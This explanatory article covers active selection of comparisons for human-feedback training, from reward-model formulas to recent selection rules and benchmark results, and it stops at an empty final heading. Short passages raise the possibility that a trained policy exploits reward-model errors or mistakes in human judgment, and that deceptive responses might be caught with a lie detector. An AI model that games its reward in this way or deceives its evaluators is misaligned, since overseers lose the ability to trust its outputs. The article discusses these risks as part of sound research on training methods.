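# Active selection of hard examples for human feedback and its side effects

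## Preference labels, reward models and what makes an output hard to judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful or polite, but that people can recognize when comparing two attempts. Judgments take time and money, and a language model can produce far more text than anyone could read, so developers have to choose which outputs people see. They can pick outputs at random or use active learning, which uses the current model to help choose what people label next, usually items for which its predictions are uncertain. Active learning can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but it also fills the training data with unusual cases, some of which are as hard for people as they are for the model. How much it helps depends on how training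 uses the labels and why the examples are hard.

### From a comparison to a trained model

Preference training starts from a language model that has already learned to continue text and imitate good answers written by people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of the field, gives the usual reasons for going beyond imitation. Good written answers are expensive, qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer to imitate, and people often find comparing two answers much easier than writing an ideal one.

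Developers collect comparisons, each made up of a prompt and two responses. A labeler, usually a hired person but sometimes another AI model, indicates which response is better. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, since political offices change hands. The labeler preferred the second answer.

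Some designs give the labeler more than two options. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players using contractors' judgments of paired video clips, each one to two seconds long. Contractors could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or declare them impossible to compare. A tie counted as half a vote for each clip. The researchers excluded the pairs declared impossible to compare, which removed some of the cases that people found hardest to judge.

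The next step is to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers usually build it from a language model by removing the final layer, which predicts the next word, and putting in one that outputs a number. No labeler ever supplies a score. Training relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which links scores to choices:

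P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference, or reward gap, is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that the labeler prefers A. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The predictions depend only on the gaps, so adding 100 to every score would not change them. If the labeler does prefer A in the first example, the reward model's penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeler prefers B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty over all comparisons, so a surprising label changes the model more than an expected one.

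As the gap grows, the formula's prediction approaches certainty, but people are never quite that reliable. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the labeler answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the prediction at 95%.

The last component is the policy, the language model that developers want to improve. It writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Without this penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift toward responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Even a reward model mistake that is rare in the comparisons can therefore matter a lot, because training pushes the policy toward responses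 that the reward model overrates.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces each score in the Bradley–Terry formula with a multiple of the log ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model.

### Finding a cut-off

Active learning collects labels in a loop. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps: train a first model on a few labels, use it to choose informative items from an unlabeled pool, get those items labeled, retrain, and repeat until the budget runs out. The test of any such method is a comparison with the random baseline, which uses the same number of labels on items drawn at random.

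A textbook case shows how large the difference can be. In it, 1,000 responses to one prompt are ordered from shortest to longest, and a labeler accepts every response up to a certain length and rejects all the longer ones. To find the cut-off, we can first ask about response 500. If the labeler accepts it, we know they would also accept the 499 shorter responses, and the cut-off lies further up. Each well-placed question halves the remaining range, so about ten are enough, because 2^10 is 1,024.

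Random questions do much worse, because most of them fall far from the cut-off and only confirm what earlier answers implied. After ten random labels, about 170 positions remain possible on average. Finding the exact cut-off requires labeling the items immediately on either side of it, which takes about 670 labels on average in random order. The advantage of choosing questions grows with the size of the problem. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta gives an example where about 20 chosen labels are as informative as a million random ones.

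All this assumes that the labeler makes no mistakes. Suppose the true cut-off is at 300, but the labeler wrongly accepts response 500 on the first question. The search then moves to the longer half and tests response 750, then 625, then 562, and so on. The labeler correctly rejects all nine of these responses, but the search still ends at 500, which is 200 places too high. The same mistake on the last question would have shifted the result by only one place. A single mistake matters less in a random sample. Of 200 random labels, about 40 would fall between 300 and 500, so one mistaken acceptance there would be outweighed by about 39 correct rejections.

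A labeler who is unlikely to err on any one question can still be likely to err at least once over several. With a 10% chance of error on each of ten questions, a labeler gets all ten right only 35% of the time.

The obvious way to deal with wrong answers is to repeat each question and take the majority answer, a method analyzed in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009). With three answers per question, an error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%, and the chance that ten majorities are all correct rises to 75%, using 30 labels. More efficient methods keep a weight on every possible cut-off and adjust the weights after each answer, so that no single answer rules out a cut-off for good. *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) proves that such methods need about 1/(1 − H(p)) times as many questions as an error-free search, where p is the error rate and H(p)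 = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For 1,000 items, that is roughly 19 questions at a 10% error rate and 340 at a 40% error rate, ignoring some smaller terms.

Both repairs assume that errors are independent and that each answer is more likely right than wrong. The second also assumes, optimistically, that the error rate is the same everywhere. *Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) observes that the most informative examples are typically the most prone to noise. A labeler who is sure about a response of 50 words or one of 5,000 will waver near the limit, where most of the search's queries fall. Similarly, when labelers compare responses, the selection method favors pairs with small reward gaps, which yield the least reliable labels. At a gap of 0.4, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that about 40% of labels will go to the lower-scoring response. The algorithm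 in *Agnostic Active Learning* copes with arbitrary noise by discarding a candidate only when statistical bounds rule it out. For cut-offs, it keeps the large reduction in labels if the noise is small relative to the accuracy wanted, but no active method can keep that reduction when the noise is large.

### Origins

Real pools rarely come in a convenient order, so a learner needs some other way to find the question that splits the remaining possibilities in half. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training several models on the same labels and asking about an input on which they split evenly. Its simplest case is the cut-off problem, which it calls the high-low game. In its analysis, which assumes the labels are always correct, the information from each answer approaches one bit as the committee grows, while the information from random questions shrinks toward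 zero.

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, used only one model and called their method uncertainty sampling. They trained it to recognize news titles on a given subject. Each of their ten subjects covered less than 0.5% of the titles, so a random sample would contain almost no positive cases. They started from three positive titles. In each of 249 rounds they then labeled the four titles whose estimated probability of being on the subject was closest to 50%, two above and two below. For most subjects, a classifier trained on the resulting 999 labels was about as good as one trained on all 319,463 titles, or better. In some cases random sampling needed 500 times as many labels to do as well.

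Lewis and Gale urged some caution about that figure, because a classifier that does better when trained on 999 examples than on 319,463 is making poor use of the larger set. They suspected that their procedure for choosing which words to count was at fault. They also pointed out that a sample chosen in this way is not random, so it cannot show how good the classifier is, and the user is left unsure when to stop. The labels came from keywords already attached to the stories, and some were odd, such as the one that counted an obituary of the ornithologist James Bond as a story about bonds. Because no person had to judge a difficult title, the experiment could not show whether the titles that were hard for the classifier would also have been hard for people.

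Christiano and colleagues applied the committee idea to human preferences. They trained several reward models on different resamplings of the comparisons, used each to predict the winner of many candidate pairs, and asked people to judge the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They called this method a crude approximation, and it made the results worse on some tasks.

### Four kinds of hard example

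Sometimes an example is hard only because the model has seen too few like it. Suppose nearly all the comparisons so far are in English, and the pool contains a prompt in Welsh that quotes a notice on a shop door and asks when the shop closes. One response gives the closing time and the other gives the opening time. Anyone who reads Welsh can easily tell which is right, but the reward model's prediction is close to 50%. A few ordinary labels on similar prompts would move it. Uncertainty that more labels would remove is called model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and it is the kind that the cut-off search exploits.

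A prediction of 50% can also be correct. Suppose someone asks what a mortgage is, and one response is an accurate two-sentence definition while the other is an equally accurate page with headings and a worked example. If half the labelers prefer each response, 50% is the right prediction. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the sources of such disagreement into ten categories and finds that most of it comes from causes such as underspecified tasks and response style. Standard reward models treat it as simple noise. This is label uncertainty (also called aleatoric uncertainty), so more labels would only measure the split more precisely, yet a selection method that looks for predictions near 50% will keep selecting such pairs. Labelers with more expertise would not help much either, because neither group is making a mistake. Someone has to specify what the asker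 wanted or decide whose preferences the model should represent. Liu and colleagues list the average preferences of everyone, those of a subgroup and those of each individual as possible targets, and treat the choice as an open problem.

Labelers can also agree on the wrong answer. Suppose a user asks for Python code that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the order. One response is a plain loop that works. The other is a neat single line that turns the list into a set and back, with a confident explanation. The labeler tries both on the list 1, 2, 2, 3, gets 1, 2, 3 each time, and prefers the neat one, which will put many other lists in the wrong order. That label teaches the reward model to score such answers highly and the policy to write more of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists, among the disputed points about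 RLHF, the possibility that a trained system learns to exploit errors in human judgment. Collecting more labels won't fix the problem, because three more people who run the same quick test will make the same mistake, and majority voting works only when errors are independent. Judging this comparison correctly might take an experienced programmer, a proper set of tests or more time. Where a response may be deceptive, a lie detector (a classifier that reads the model's internal activity) could help decide which cases deserve that extra effort.

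The remaining kind of hard comparison is one where the reward model is confident but wrong. Suppose longer answers won most of the past comparisons, and the reward model has learned to score them higher. A labeler is then asked to compare two responses to a question about which way the Nile flows. One correctly says north in a single sentence, and the other argues for south over three paragraphs. The reward model scores the long answer 3 points higher, which means it predicts a 95% chance that the labeler will prefer it. Any labeler with a map would choose the short one, and that label would be very informative, with a penalty of about 3 compared with 0.05 for the expected label. But uncertainty sampling skips the comparison because the model's prediction is far from 50%.

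Dasgupta shows that such a blind spot can be permanent. In his example, the data form four groups along a line, holding 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the cases. The first random labels are likely to come from the two large groups, which puts the estimated cut-off in the third group. The learner then selects every later case from the third group and none from the second, about which it is "mistakenly confident". Even with unlimited labels, it ends with an error rate of 5%, when 2.5% was achievable. An ordinary labeler could correct the mistake if shown a case from the second group. People or models can deliberately search for such failures, and a random draw would land in the overlooked group one time in twenty.

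## Scoring comparisons by how much a label would teach

To choose comparisons for labeling, a developer ranks them by a selection score. The simplest scores use only the reward model's predicted preference p, the probability that the labeler picks the first response. Uncertainty sampling amounts to ranking comparisons by entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable the label is. The formula is the same H(p) as in the cut-off search with labeler errors, except that p is now the predicted preference instead of the error rate. A prediction of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit, 90% has 0.47 and 95% has 0.29. Since p depends only on the reward gap, the comparisons with the smallest gaps have the highest entropy.

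Another simple score is the size of the gap itself, |r(A) − r(B)|, which ranks comparisons in the opposite order. It would pick out the comparison about the Nile, where the reward model scored the wrong answer much higher. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) notes that this score suits a developer whose main aim is to find high-scoring responses. But once a reward model has had some training, its confident predictions are mostly right, and labels that confirm them add little.

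Neither score distinguishes model uncertainty from label uncertainty, because both produce the same 50% prediction. Separating them requires more than one prediction per comparison.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

A committee of reward models, like the one Christiano and colleagues trained, is known as an ensemble. Its members differ in their random starting weights, and often in which comparisons each one sees. Suppose an ensemble has four members, and p₁ to p₄ are their predictions for a comparison, with average p̄. Two scores measure how much the members disagree:

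Variance = average of (pₖ − p̄)²

Information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(pₖ)

The second score, used in BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Three pairs of responses show what it adds.

| Pair | Members' predictions | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Information gain | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
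| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling ranks A and B equally because both score 1 bit. Every member gives the two responses in A even odds, so neither label would favor one member over another. In B, two members give the first response a high probability of being preferred, and the other two give it a low probability. If all four start with equal weight and the labeler prefers the first response, Bayes' rule raises the combined weight of the two members that predicted this from 50% to 90%. Uncertainty about which two members are right falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, and this reduction of 0.53 bits is the information gain.

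*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, gives the general rule behind this example. Total uncertainty is the sum of model uncertainty and label uncertainty, whether measured by entropy or variance. For pair B, the total entropy of 1 bit splits into 0.53 bits of model uncertainty and 0.47 bits of label uncertainty. The label's total variance of 0.25 splits into 0.16 and 0.09, respectively.

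Variance and information gain usually rank comparisons similarly, but information gain gives more weight to disagreement when predictions are near 0 or 1. Predictions of 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4 have the same variance (0.01) as predictions of 0.99, 0.99, 0.79 and 0.79, but the information gain is about 0.03 bits for the first set and 0.09 for the second. The second is higher because a surprising label would be strong evidence against the members that predicted 0.99.

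Variance computed from the members' raw scores can overstate how much they disagree. Only reward gaps affect predictions, so two members can make identical predictions while their scores differ by 100. Developers can avoid this by measuring the variance of the predicted preferences or of the reward gaps, or by training every member to keep its scores centered on zero.

Pair C scores zero on both measures of disagreement. That is reasonable if the members are right. If they have all learned the same mistake, such as a preference for long answers, the label would be very informative, but there is no way to tell this from their predictions.

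### Fisher information

A different approach asks how precisely a label would pin down the reward model's parameters. It is easiest to follow for the reward model's final layer, which computes a response's score as a weighted sum of a list of numbers. That list, the representation, is what the earlier layers produce from the prompt and response. Let d be the representation of the first response minus that of the second. A label on this comparison contributes the following Fisher information about the weights:

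I = p(1 − p) d dᵀ

Here d dᵀ is a matrix holding the product of every pair of entries in d. The factor p(1 − p) is largest for a tie (a reward gap of 0), where it equals 0.25. It falls to about 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. If only that factor mattered, near-ties would be the best choice, as in uncertainty sampling.

But two nearly identical responses are also a near-tie, and comparing them reveals almost nothing about what makes a response good. The other factor, d dᵀ, accounts for this because it grows with the difference between the responses' representations. Suppose the reward model has a single feature with weight 1, so the reward gap equals the difference in that feature.

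| Reward gap | Predicted preference | p(1 − p) | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.407 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.283 |

A label provides the most information at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the model predicts a 92% preference. With thousands of features, two responses can differ a great deal and still tie, for example when one is more accurate and the other more polite. But responses with very different representations tend to have different scores too, which is why Shen and colleagues favor moderate reward gaps over the smallest ones. They compare pairs with very large gaps to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, from which we would learn little about either player's ability.

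They also want the chosen comparisons to cover the representation space, so the differences d should point in many directions. For this they use D-optimality, a criterion from the classical theory of experiments that selects the set of comparisons whose summed Fisher information has the largest determinant. Suppose there are two features and every candidate is a near-tie with a weight of 0.25. If two comparisons both have a difference of 2 in the first feature and none in the second, the determinant is 0 because they give no information about the second feature. If one has a difference of 2 in only the first feature and the other has a difference of 2 in only the second, the determinant is 1.

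One version of the method also counts the information from earlier labels, which brings it close to BALD. If the uncertainty about the weights has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, multiplying the determinant by a factor k removes ½ log₂ k bits of uncertainty. One more unit of information about a feature therefore removes about 0.007 bits if earlier labels have supplied 100 units, but 0.5 bits if they have supplied only 1. Pair A in the four-member example could have the maximum weight of 0.25 and still be a poor choice, because earlier labels had already shown that it was a tie.

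Shen and colleagues compared eight scoring rules, including entropy, the largest reward gap and a version of BALD for batches. They used prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The two D-optimal rules ranked new responses most accurately, and their results varied the least. The labels came from existing reward models, so the experiments left out the disagreements between people that make some near-ties uninformative. The formula also treats all layers below the final one as fixed, although training changes them too. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody has fully studied how good such approximations are for deep reward models.

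### Scores from the policy's gradients

DPO has no separate reward model to supply a representation. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, use the policy's gradients instead. The gradient of a response's score, which DPO computes from the policy's own probabilities, lists how much the score would change if each of the policy's parameters moved slightly. For a candidate comparison, let d be the gradient for the first response minus the gradient for the second. The selection score is:

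√(dᵀ V⁻¹ d)

The matrix V is the sum of d dᵀ over the comparisons already selected, and it lowers the score of candidates similar to those comparisons. Suppose 100 selected comparisons have gradient differences of length 1 in the same direction, and one has a gradient difference of length 1 at right angles to it. A new comparison whose gradient difference also has length 1 scores 0.1 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

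For a model with fixed lower layers, the gradient with respect to the final weights is the representation, so this score is closely related to Fisher information. The main difference is that the score omits the factor p(1 − p). A confident prediction therefore does not lower a comparison's score, and a comparison like the Nile example could be chosen if its gradients were unlike those of comparisons already selected.

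The gradient of a model with 7 billion parameters has 7 billion entries, and V would have the square of that number. To make the calculation manageable, Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for a small set of added parameters (LoRA), then compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves the relations between gradients. They also rescale every gradient to the same size, because a gradient's size depends on the length of the response. Their paper is inconsistent about whether the score without this rescaling would favor short responses or long ones.

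In each round of their experiments, the policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 possible comparisons. The method picked 50 of them, updating V after each pick, and a reward model supplied the labels. Policies trained this way generally earned higher average rewards than policies trained on random choices. An earlier method that relies partly on large reward gaps did worse than random selection on one model, Llama-2. Lin and colleagues suggest that choosing large gaps helps early on, when many of them reflect mistakes, but wastes labels later. The reward models that supplied the labels also graded the results, so the experiments do not show that people would see the same improvement.

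The case for this score rests partly on a theorem that, with high probability, the error in an estimated reward gap is at most a constant times the selection score plus a small remainder. The proof covers very wide, simple, fully connected networks and assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula. One step it needs is still unproved for transformers, the networks that language models use.

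A further experiment suggests that the best comparisons to label depend on the model. Lin and colleagues made two versions of Google's Gemma-2B by fine-tuning it on different data, then trained both on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best results for one version and the worst for the other. Comparisons chosen to suit the current model may therefore suit its successor poorly, and random comparisons would be less likely to have this problem.

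### A test on summaries

All the scores that target model uncertainty depend on a good estimate of it. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested such estimates on a language task. Their training pool was 92,858 existing human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and their reward model had 417 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human judgment on the one with the highest selection score, until it had 4,096 labels.

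They tried three methods. The first was uncertainty sampling. The second ranked comparisons by the variance of an ensemble's predictions, much as Christiano and colleagues had done with robots and Atari games. The third, Thompson sampling, picked a member of the ensemble at random and took the candidate that this member scored highest. Over five runs, none was significantly more accurate than the random baseline.

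The cause could have been poor estimates of uncertainty, a poor way of turning them into scores, or a pool in which all comparisons were about equally informative. To find out, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full set of human judgments and treated its predictions as the true preference probabilities, which real data never provide. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities and checked whether the members disagreed most on the comparisons where their average was furthest from the truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was only 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, so even in the larger ensemble, disagreement accounted for about 13% of the variation in error.

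They offer two explanations, which apply to different methods. Uncertainty sampling selects comparisons with high total uncertainty, and in this dataset label uncertainty was often large and varied widely between comparisons. It could easily outweigh model uncertainty, so the method selected pairs like A.

The variance score should avoid that problem, because it ignores doubt that all members share. Gleave and Irving suspect that it failed because the members were too alike. The members all started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random weights of the new final layer and the selection of training comparisons, so they tended to make the same mistakes. Many of the comparisons that the ensemble got wrong probably looked like pair C. Starting from a pretrained model reduces the number of labels needed, but if this explanation is right, it also removes the diversity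 that an ensemble needs to show which labels would help. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller models separately, which would restore some diversity but take considerable compute.

The result has limits, several of which they point out. Judging summaries is a narrow task, so random comparisons may already have covered it well. The algorithm could choose only among existing pairs of summaries, and new pairs might have been more informative. There was also little room for improvement, since the 417-million-parameter model agreed with labelers only 62% of the time even when trained on all the human judgments, and guessing would have achieved 50%.

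### Better estimates since 2025

More recent work has tried to improve the estimates without training many complete models. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, replace the ensemble with a Laplace approximation. After ordinary training, they measure how quickly the training error rises as the final layer's weights move away from their best values. Where it rises slowly, many different weights fit the labels about equally well, so the model is uncertain. The final layer has only about 500 weights, so the calculation takes little compute.

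Their test on language was small, using a 70-million-parameter model and labels from another reward model. After 1,400 labels, accuracy averaged over three runs was 59.7% for the best version of their method and 56.1% for the random baseline. In a single run with 3,500 labels, the baseline fell to 54.9%, which suggests a lot of noise. The best result in that run, 63.5%, came from the setting that gave no weight to their variance score, so it is weak evidence that better variance estimates caused the gain.

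In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) work with a much larger reward model, of about 9 billion parameters. They attach an ensemble of small output networks to it and use the ensemble's uncertainty to guide which responses to compare. They report needing less than a tenth as many labels as standard training, but that figure also reflects continuous updates to both the reward model and the policy, and a change to the policy's training signal. The labels came from a simulator based on a larger language model. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) update their estimate of the reward model's parameters, and the uncertainty around it, after each new answer. Their method was better calibrated and needed fewer labels than other Bayesian methods, but they tested it on simulated control tasks that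 did not involve language.

*RewardUQ* compares four methods of estimating uncertainty in reward scores: an ensemble of small output networks on a shared model, an ensemble that adapts every layer, random removal of parts of the network (dropout), and a Laplace approximation of the final layer. Each method gives every response a range of plausible scores, and a prediction counts as confident if the two responses' ranges do not overlap. The evaluation rewards confident predictions that are right and penalizes confident ones that are wrong. The Laplace approximation did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks on one of the three training datasets.

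The model's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that leave the underlying model fixed did much better when that model had already learned to predict preferences. When they started from a general-purpose model, they did worse than the two methods that adjust the whole network. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

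The specialized starting models were trained on about 26 million comparisons. A developer can download one instead of collecting that many labels, but it is likely to help most when the new preferences resemble those in its training data. A suitable starting model may not exist for an unfamiliar task, where a good estimate of uncertainty would be most valuable.

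## Choosing the pair of responses and the batch

Developers usually start with a prompt and several candidate responses. Thirty responses make 435 possible pairs, and labelers will probably see only one of those pairs. Labelers work in parallel, so developers have to choose many comparisons at once and decide how many labels to collect before retraining the models and choosing again.

Researchers disagree most about how to choose the pair of responses. Some favor two responses that the reward model scores almost equally, while others favor pairing a clearly good response with a clearly bad one.

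### The case for near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, set a precise goal, which is to predict the winner of every comparison in a pool. Only the sign of each reward gap matters, not its size. The labels collected so far give each gap an estimate and a margin of error. If the whole range of plausible gaps lies on one side of zero, the winner is clear, and further labels on that comparison add little even if the range is wide. Their simpler algorithm therefore picks the comparison with the most remaining uncertainty:

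remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated reward gap|

Suppose three comparisons have estimated gaps of 3, 0.5 and 0, with margins of error of 2, 1 and 0.2. Subtracting each gap from its margin of error gives remaining uncertainties of −1, 0.5 and 0.2, so the algorithm picks the second comparison. Uncertainty sampling would pick the third, and a method based only on the margin of error would pick the first.

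Zhao and Jun give an example where this saves many labels. There are d comparisons, and each depends on its own feature, so a label on one gives no information about the others. One comparison is a near-tie with a reward gap of ε, and the rest have a gap of 1. The number of labels needed to tell a gap from zero grows as 1/gap², so the near-tie needs about 1/ε² labels. A method that reduces uncertainty evenly uses about 1/ε² labels on every comparison, or d/ε² in total, while their method needs about d + 1/ε². For 100 comparisons and a near-tie gap of 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

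A more elaborate version of the algorithm comes with a guarantee. With high probability it gets every winner right, and the number of labels it needs depends mainly on this quantity:

ρ* = the smallest achievable value, over all ways of dividing up the labels, of the largest (variance of estimated gap) / gap²

The maximum is over all comparisons in the pool, so a pool with clear winners needs fewer labels than one with many near-ties. If the gaps are bounded, ρ* is within a constant factor of the matching term in a lower bound that applies to every method with the same guarantee.

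The proof assumes that each reward gap is a weighted sum of fixed features, that labels exactly follow the Bradley–Terry formula or a similar one, and that the pool is fixed and contains no exact ties. The algorithm also has to collect a second set of labels on everything it chose, because the error bound does not hold for labels that influenced later choices. Real pools probably do contain ties, such as the two mortgage definitions that labelers preferred equally often. Even without an exact tie, a gap of 0.01 takes about 10,000 times as many labels as a gap of 1 to tell which response is better.

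Zhao and Jun tested the simpler algorithm on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, training only a final layer on top of a fixed 2-billion-parameter model. Averaged over 50 runs, it predicted preferences more accurately than random selection and four other methods. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up later. In a test of the elaborate algorithm on synthetic data, uncertainty sampling did much worse than every other method. It used its labels on 40 near-ties that were all similar and learned little about the other 60 comparisons. Picking the smallest gaps is therefore a poor strategy even by this standard. Zhao and Jun leave open how improvements in the reward model affect the policy.

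*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) instead favors comparisons that people can answer with confidence, because its model of how they respond accounts for their reliability.

### The case for wide gaps

The argument for pairing responses with wide gaps in quality comes mostly from work on DPO. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even when it can already write a better one than either.

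The first test of this hypothesis used bold headings, which are easy to count. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model used 5.9 bold headings per response on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. But training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Pairs with three headings in each response left the average almost unchanged, at 6.1. The experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that DPO can push a trend far beyond the training data.

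Geng and colleagues then used model size instead of labels, always preferring the response of a 3-billion-parameter model to that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, a leading open model at the time, on a set of 11 benchmarks. Labeling Tülu 3's comparisons with GPT-4o had cost about $10,000.

*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that large gaps speed up DPO's convergence when the policy's own probabilities favor the same response. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), however, the most effective pairs usually combined a response two standard deviations above the average reward with one two standard deviations below it. They did better than pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which have the widest gap, while pairs with small gaps did poorly.

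*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) varied the minimum difference in ratings between paired responses from one to five points. The policy's win rate changed by only 2.4 percentage points and was highest at a minimum of three, even though the number of usable pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815. Every run required a gap of at least one point, so this experiment shows only that widening an already clear gap has little effect.

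### ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared both kinds of selection, training reward models and policies on the results. Their pipeline repeats five steps for each batch of 64 prompts:

1. Thirty language models, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, each answer every prompt.
2. An ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a fixed reward model predicts each response's score. The average prediction, plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation, gives a range of plausible scores.
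3. A selection rule picks two responses to each prompt.
4. A judge, the AI model Qwen 3 235B, rates both responses from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The response with the higher average wins.
5. The ensemble trains on the labels collected so far, and the next batch begins.

An example with five responses shows how the selection rules differ.

| Response | Predicted score | Plausible range |
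|---|---|---|
| V | 3 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| W | 2.5 | 2 to 3 |
| X | 0 | −2 to 2 |
| Y | −0.5 | −2.5 to 1.5 |
| Z | −3 | −3.5 to −2.5 |

InfoMax picks the pair whose predicted preference is most uncertain. Here that is X and Y, because the probability that X wins could be anywhere from 3% to 99%. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest possible score gap, which is V and Z, at 7. DRTS (double reversed Thompson sampling) draws a random score from each response's range and picks the response with the highest score, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. Here it always picks Z as the weak response, but one time in eight it pairs Z with W instead of V, which adds some variety. An older rule, DTS, looks for the best response both times and so picks V and W.

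Melikidze and colleagues then trained new reward models and DPO policies on each set of comparisons, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows the improvement over that model. The policy column gives the average improvement on four benchmarks, which cover mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. RewardBench 2 tests how well a reward model recognizes better responses. The quality gap is the difference between the judge's average ratings of the winning and losing responses.

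| Selection rule | Quality gap | Policy | Reward model (RewardBench 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Fixed large-versus-small pairing | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The fixed pairing always labels Qwen 3 32B's response as preferred over Qwen 3 0.6B's, without using the judge. It produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model. DRTS and DeltaUCB did well on both.

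Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by either rule did better than policies trained on 60,000 random ones. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 chosen comparisons to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

The evidence is much stronger for policies than for reward models. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the DeltaUCB runs with five random seeds, the average improvements were +0.101 for policies and +0.282 for reward models. The reward model average is almost the same as the random baseline's +0.278, which comes from a single run. They also tuned the active rules separately for policies and reward models, so DeltaUCB's +0.120 and +0.339 come from different sets of comparisons.

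The policy result depends on the training algorithm. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO, random selection scored +0.166 on the full dataset and DeltaUCB scored +0.175, although DeltaUCB came close to its best score with far fewer labels. The result also depends on having some weak responses to choose from. When only the 15 largest models supplied responses, DRTS's improvement under DPO fell from +0.112 to +0.017. A developer who samples only from a strong policy may therefore find few wide gaps in quality between responses. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) examines that setting.

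Using an AI judge probably also affected the results. The judge ran without randomness, so it would always label a given near-tie the same way, whereas people often waver. Human labels might therefore have made InfoMax look even worse. But more than half of DeltaUCB's policy improvement came from the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, which also relies on an AI judge, and human raters might find a smaller improvement. The judge used by Melikidze and colleagues agreed with human choices on AlpacaEval data 62.7% of the time.

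### Different data for reward models and policies

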